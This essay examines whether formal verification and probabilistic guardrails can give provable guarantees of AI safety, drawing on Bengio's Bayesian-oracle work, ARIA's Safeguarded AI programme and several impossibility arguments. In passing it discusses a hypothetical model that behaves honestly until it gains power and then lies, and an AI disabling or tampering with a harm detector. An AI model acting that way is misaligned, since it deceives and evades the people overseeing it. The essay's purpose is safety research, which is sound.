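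The first applications would include computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that work only in a permitted area or for a limited time. These specifications need no model of human behaviour. The login rule must hold whatever an attacker types. It also holds when a thief logs in with a stolen password, because the credentials are still the right ones.

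### Bounding the probability of harm

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) study how a verifier could work when nobody knows which world model is right. Like SARA shield, their guardrail checks each action before the machine takes it. They imagine a committee of wise people who hold different theories of the world, one of which is correct. If a single member's warning were enough to block an action, the committee would never overlook a danger that the correct theory predicts, but it would also block many safe actions. Bengio and colleagues therefore disregard theories that the evidence has made implausible.

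Each theory starts with a prior probability, which the program updates as data arrive. The program ranks the theories from most to least probable and divides each one's probability by the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. It keeps the theories for which the result is at least α, a number the designers choose. It then estimates the risk of an action as the highest risk under any remaining theory.

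Suppose an assistant is about to send a user a blunt message, and there are three theories about how the user will react. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Theory | Probability | Running total | Probability ÷ total | Risk of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.00 | 1% |
| B | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.33 | 5% |
| C | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 40% |

If α is 0.2, the program drops theory C and estimates the risk at 5%. If α is 0.05, it keeps all three theories and estimates the risk at 40%. An average weighted by probability gives 6.1%. With a limit of 10%, the assistant may send the message if the estimate is 5% or 6.1%, but not if it is 40%.

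Bengio and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the estimate never falls below the true risk, as long as α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory. Because the data come from the true theory, the chance that the theory's probability ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ. Otherwise, its probability stays above α, so the program keeps the true theory and the estimate is at least as high as the true risk.

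With 1,024 equally likely theories, 95% confidence requires an α below about 0.00005, so the program must consider very improbable theories. The theorem also requires the true theory to be on the list with a prior above zero, so it gives no guarantee if no theory on the list describes how the user will really react.

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail in a simulated game with 1,024 possible theories. On each of up to 25 turns, a program chose one of ten options. Its reward was the number of features the option shared with a hidden list, plus random noise, and the game exploded if the reward was too high. With α close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, which prevented most explosions but earned little reward. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. Intermediate values did about as well as the simple average. Even a guardrail given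 the hidden list allowed many explosions when the limit on risk was 10% per action, because 25 actions at that risk would cause an explosion 93% of the time.

In this game, harm occurs when a number crosses a threshold. In the theory, harm is a variable H that is either 1 or 0. Bengio and colleagues assume that someone has already specified H, possibly in ordinary language. Developers would not have to write the definition as a formula, but they would need a process that produces data about harm. The paper leaves that process to future work.

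Such data may not be enough to identify harm. Suppose H is meant to represent a user's distress and the data come from a detector. Under one theory, H means that the user is distressed, and under another, it means that the detector reports distress. Both theories make the same predictions while the detector works, so the data cannot distinguish between them. When the detector makes a mistake, the data favour the wrong theory. Bengio and colleagues suggest treating any tampering with the record as a harm in itself. That could stop an AI from disabling the detector, but it does not help if the detector misreads a face.

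### What ARIA has built

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, has committed £59 million to a programme called Safeguarded AI, which began in mid-2024 under Dalrymple and will run until the end of 2027. In the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann explains that the programme originally aimed to show AI doing useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so help build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper".

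ARIA has since dropped much of this plan. In 2025 it cancelled an £18 million award to develop the machine learning the gatekeeper needed. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models were improving so fast that they would probably acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA also cancelled a second round of funding for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. Its *Safeguarded AI* says this was partly because AI progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk models might not become openly available. Ammann, Dalrymple's successor as director, adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely.

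The programme still funds mathematicians and computer scientists designing languages for world models, specifications and proofs. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists some of this work as closed and some as active, including a project led by Calinescu, who also worked on the home-care robot ALMI. In an earlier project on applications, the company HASH interviewed more than 80 people working in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their processes.

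The main demonstrations are still to come. In November 2025, Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between parts of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems. ARIA now invites teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, the teams will work in eight-week sprints, and a separate partner will attack each verified system. The agency planned to notify the latest applicants on 30 November 2026. An American military programme had already shown that verified software could withstand such attacks on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board.

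A firewall's specification hardly involves human behaviour. It might be G (packet passes → sender is on the approved list), which can hold no matter what attackers send. If an employee adds an attacker to the list by mistake, the formula still holds. A supply chain depends much more on people, because doctors, patients and warehouse staff all affect how much medicine is needed and when it arrives.

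For the longer term, Ammann describes specifications that limit the probability of a harmful outcome relative to what would happen if the system did nothing. This makes inaction the default, which causal definitions of harm leave unspecified, but people must still decide which outcomes are harmful and what risk is acceptable. The programme treats these as questions for the social sciences, and seeks research on how groups with different preferences could deliberate or bargain over the answers.

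### Objections about bodies, people and bridges

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds supports research on proof but considers many of the claims made for it exaggerated. Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a widely used tool that searches for inputs on which a program breaks its stated properties. Hatfield-Dodds objects, for example, that even a small language model contains billions of numbers, far more than verification tools can usefully handle.

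The framework addresses this by letting the verifier check the AI's output instead of the AI. SARA shield does this for the outputs of a controller that nobody has analysed. The approach works when someone can calculate an output's effects, as with a robot's planned path, but it offers much less for a chatbot's reply to a worried patient.

Human bodies are also hard to model. In a talk, Hatfield-Dodds says that Tegmark and Omohundro proposed requiring proof that whatever a DNA synthesiser makes is safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds estimates that this would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since biologists do not know what much of the genetic material in the human body does. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a perfect model of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells.

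They describe a narrower requirement, that the machine cannot make certain known pathogens. Engineers could specify this as a comparison between the requested sequence and a list, with no model of the body. The proof would not cover a new pathogen missing from the list.

No similar list exists of the ways a chatbot might mislead people. A reader may repeat its answer to anyone, and even a genuine photograph can deceive if it has the wrong caption. Supporters of proof tend to respond by narrowing the claim to secure software and hardware. That is a reasonable place to start, but it gives up the guarantee that people won't be misled.

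Dalrymple and colleagues offer a general argument that adequate world models are possible. They say that an AI can seriously endanger humanity only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, and infer that if it can, the world must be predictable enough to model. This inference is weaker than it looks, because an AI needs only one plan that works and can adjust it along the way, whereas a verifier has to cover everything that might go wrong. The AI's own model of the world might also be accurate but impossible for people to read.

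The most widely applicable objection is that proof leaves the problem unsolved and has, in Hatfield-Dodds's words, "just moved it around a bit", because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time examining specific threats. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That explicitness was an advantage with V, the robot arm's limit on hand speed, but it is less of an advantage if the world model is itself a neural network that nobody can inspect.

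Engineers could formalise the rules of bridge design and prove that a new bridge follows them, and bridges that follow them rarely fall down. But the rules were made for engineers who want the bridge to stand. An AI trying to make a bridge collapse could search for a design that satisfies every rule and still fails. A well-designed bridge can also fail because of what other people do. In 2024 a container ship lost power and brought down the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore. To cover such accidents, the world model used in the proof would have to include ships, and eventually the crews and companies that maintain them.

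A customer or regulator needs evidence that a proof applies to the system in front of them, which Ammann lists as an open problem. Rechecking the proof's logic would not supply that evidence.

### Whether specification is now the main obstacle

Writing the proofs used to take the most work. The success rates for AI-written proofs that Tegmark gave in 2025 already suggested that this was changing, and AI models have continued to improve. In a case that Ammann cites, Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote a 16,000-line scientific software package on its own, which would have taken engineers between 2 and 17 weeks. ARIA's decision to stop funding special-purpose models for writing proofs is further evidence of this change.

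Ammann argues that as proofs become easier to produce, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to examine carefully. For ordinary software, these are probably now the main obstacle.

Proof remains difficult for systems that contain neural networks. Ammann says it may be infeasible to prove directly that a network keeps a power grid stable. One alternative is to train a second network as a certificate, which assigns a number to every state of the grid. If that number always falls as the controller acts, the grid settles down. A certificate is hard to find but much easier to check. It serves the same purpose as the invariant in the arm's proof.

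Better proofs and formulas cannot establish how people behave or whether the sensors read them correctly, so where people are involved, someone also has to measure both.

AI can still help people write specifications. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using it to find cases where two candidate specifications give different results. For the dressing robot's curtain rule, an AI could ask users in advance what the robot should do when they are undressed and upset. Their answers would be better evidence than five experts' guesses, although people may feel differently when it happens.

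### What Rice's theorem rules out

Some critics argue that guarantees of AI safety are impossible in principle, often relying on Rice's theorem. The theorem shows that if some programs have a certain behavioural property and others lack it, no program can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

No program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a property such as "never causes harm". Suppose a perfect harm checker existed. For any program P, one could build a second program that runs P in isolation, so that P can do no damage, and then executes a harmful command. The second program causes harm if and only if P finishes, so the checker would reveal whether P ever finishes. Turing proved that no program can do this for every P.

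The theorem rules out only a checker that gives a correct answer for every possible program. Engineers do not have to certify arbitrary programs, so they can build a system from parts that they know how to check, as the designers of SARA shield did, and redesign it if the proof fails. They can also impose a time limit, which guarantees that the program stops. The theorem also does not apply to a checker that may answer "don't know", because it need not decide every case.

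The theorem also does not show that anyone will fail to write a property down. It applies only to properties already exact enough that every program either has them or lacks them, so it does not support the view that safety is nonspecifiable. The difficulty with distress or manipulation comes earlier, in finding a property that matches what people intend.

### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

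Panigrahy and Sharan (2026), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, use related ideas to prove that no AI system can have all of these qualities at once:

| Quality | Definition |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The system never gives a wrong answer, though it may say "don't know". |
| Trust | A group of people assume that the system is accurate. |
| Human-level reasoning | Whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has some chance of solving it too. |

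In the simplest version of the proof, the AI has to say whether a given program always stops. Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program that queries the AI about whether the program itself always stops. The program runs forever if the AI answers yes and stops at once if the AI gives any other answer.

An accurate AI cannot say that this program stops, because the program would then not stop. The AI must therefore give another answer, which makes the program stop. Anyone who assumes that the AI is accurate can prove that the program stops, but the AI can never say so. By the definition in the table, it therefore does not reason at a human level. Retraining the AI on this program does not help, because a similar program exists for the new version.

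The same argument works for harm. A program could ask the AI whether the program is harmless and do something harmful if the answer is yes. The AI has to abstain, so the program never does any harm, and people who trust the AI can prove this. The theorem requires that the AI always finishes and does nothing harmful while it checks. Panigrahy and Sharan also prove a version for systems that give probabilities. If such a system's probabilities are always within 0.25 of the true values, it must always abstain on some program that stops at least 99% of the time.

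The theorem depends on its definition of human-level reasoning, under which one contrived failure is enough to disqualify a system that solves every practical problem. Trust matters because people use it as a premise in their proof. People can fail in a similar way. If a program asks Dana whether it will stop and then does the opposite of what Dana says, Dana cannot answer correctly, but a bystander who hears the answer can.

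The theorem limits a guardrail's usefulness more than its safety. A guardrail that blocks every program it cannot classify will block some harmless ones, but it need not let any harmful ones through. Panigrahy and Sharan describe the result as a worst case and accept that such a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

Time limits do not fully remove the difficulty. For any limit of T steps, Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program that does not stop within the limit. People who trust the AI can prove this in a few lines, but the AI needs almost T steps to answer. A problem that is unsolvable by Rice's theorem can therefore become solvable but take far too long to solve.

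### Arvan's argument about testing

In the Scientific American article *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, the philosopher Marcus Arvan argues that nobody can reliably establish that a language model is aligned. A model that has learned to tell the truth would behave the same in every safe test as one that has learned to tell the truth until it gains power over humanity and then lie. He says there are always infinitely many such misaligned alternatives, and that studying a model's internal workings does not rule them out, because that evidence also comes from a tiny share of possible situations.

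The argument rests on the premise that the only evidence is a limited number of observed cases and that the model could have learned any pattern that fits them. The conclusion follows from that premise, but the same reasoning applies to everything else. No number of safe crossings can rule out that a bridge will later collapse. Engineers trust the bridge because they know how it works, which excludes most of the patterns that would fit its record.

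Arvan also concludes that people would probably discover misalignment only after it had caused harm. The existence of infinitely many bad patterns does not establish this, because it does not show how likely training is to produce one of them. Estimating that likelihood would require evidence about how models learn.

A proof can avoid the premise because it covers inputs that nobody has tested. A programmer who reads a ten-line program can see whether it contains an instruction to start lying on a certain date. Nobody can read a language model this way, so Arvan's argument is a serious warning against relying on good test results. It is also a reason for designers to put a verified limit around the model, because that limit holds whatever the model has learned.

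Bengio and colleagues' guardrail would treat Arvan's two models as two theories that no test can tell apart. If the designers had assigned enough prior probability to the dishonest model, the guardrail would keep that theory and block any action that gave the model such power, even if the model was honest.
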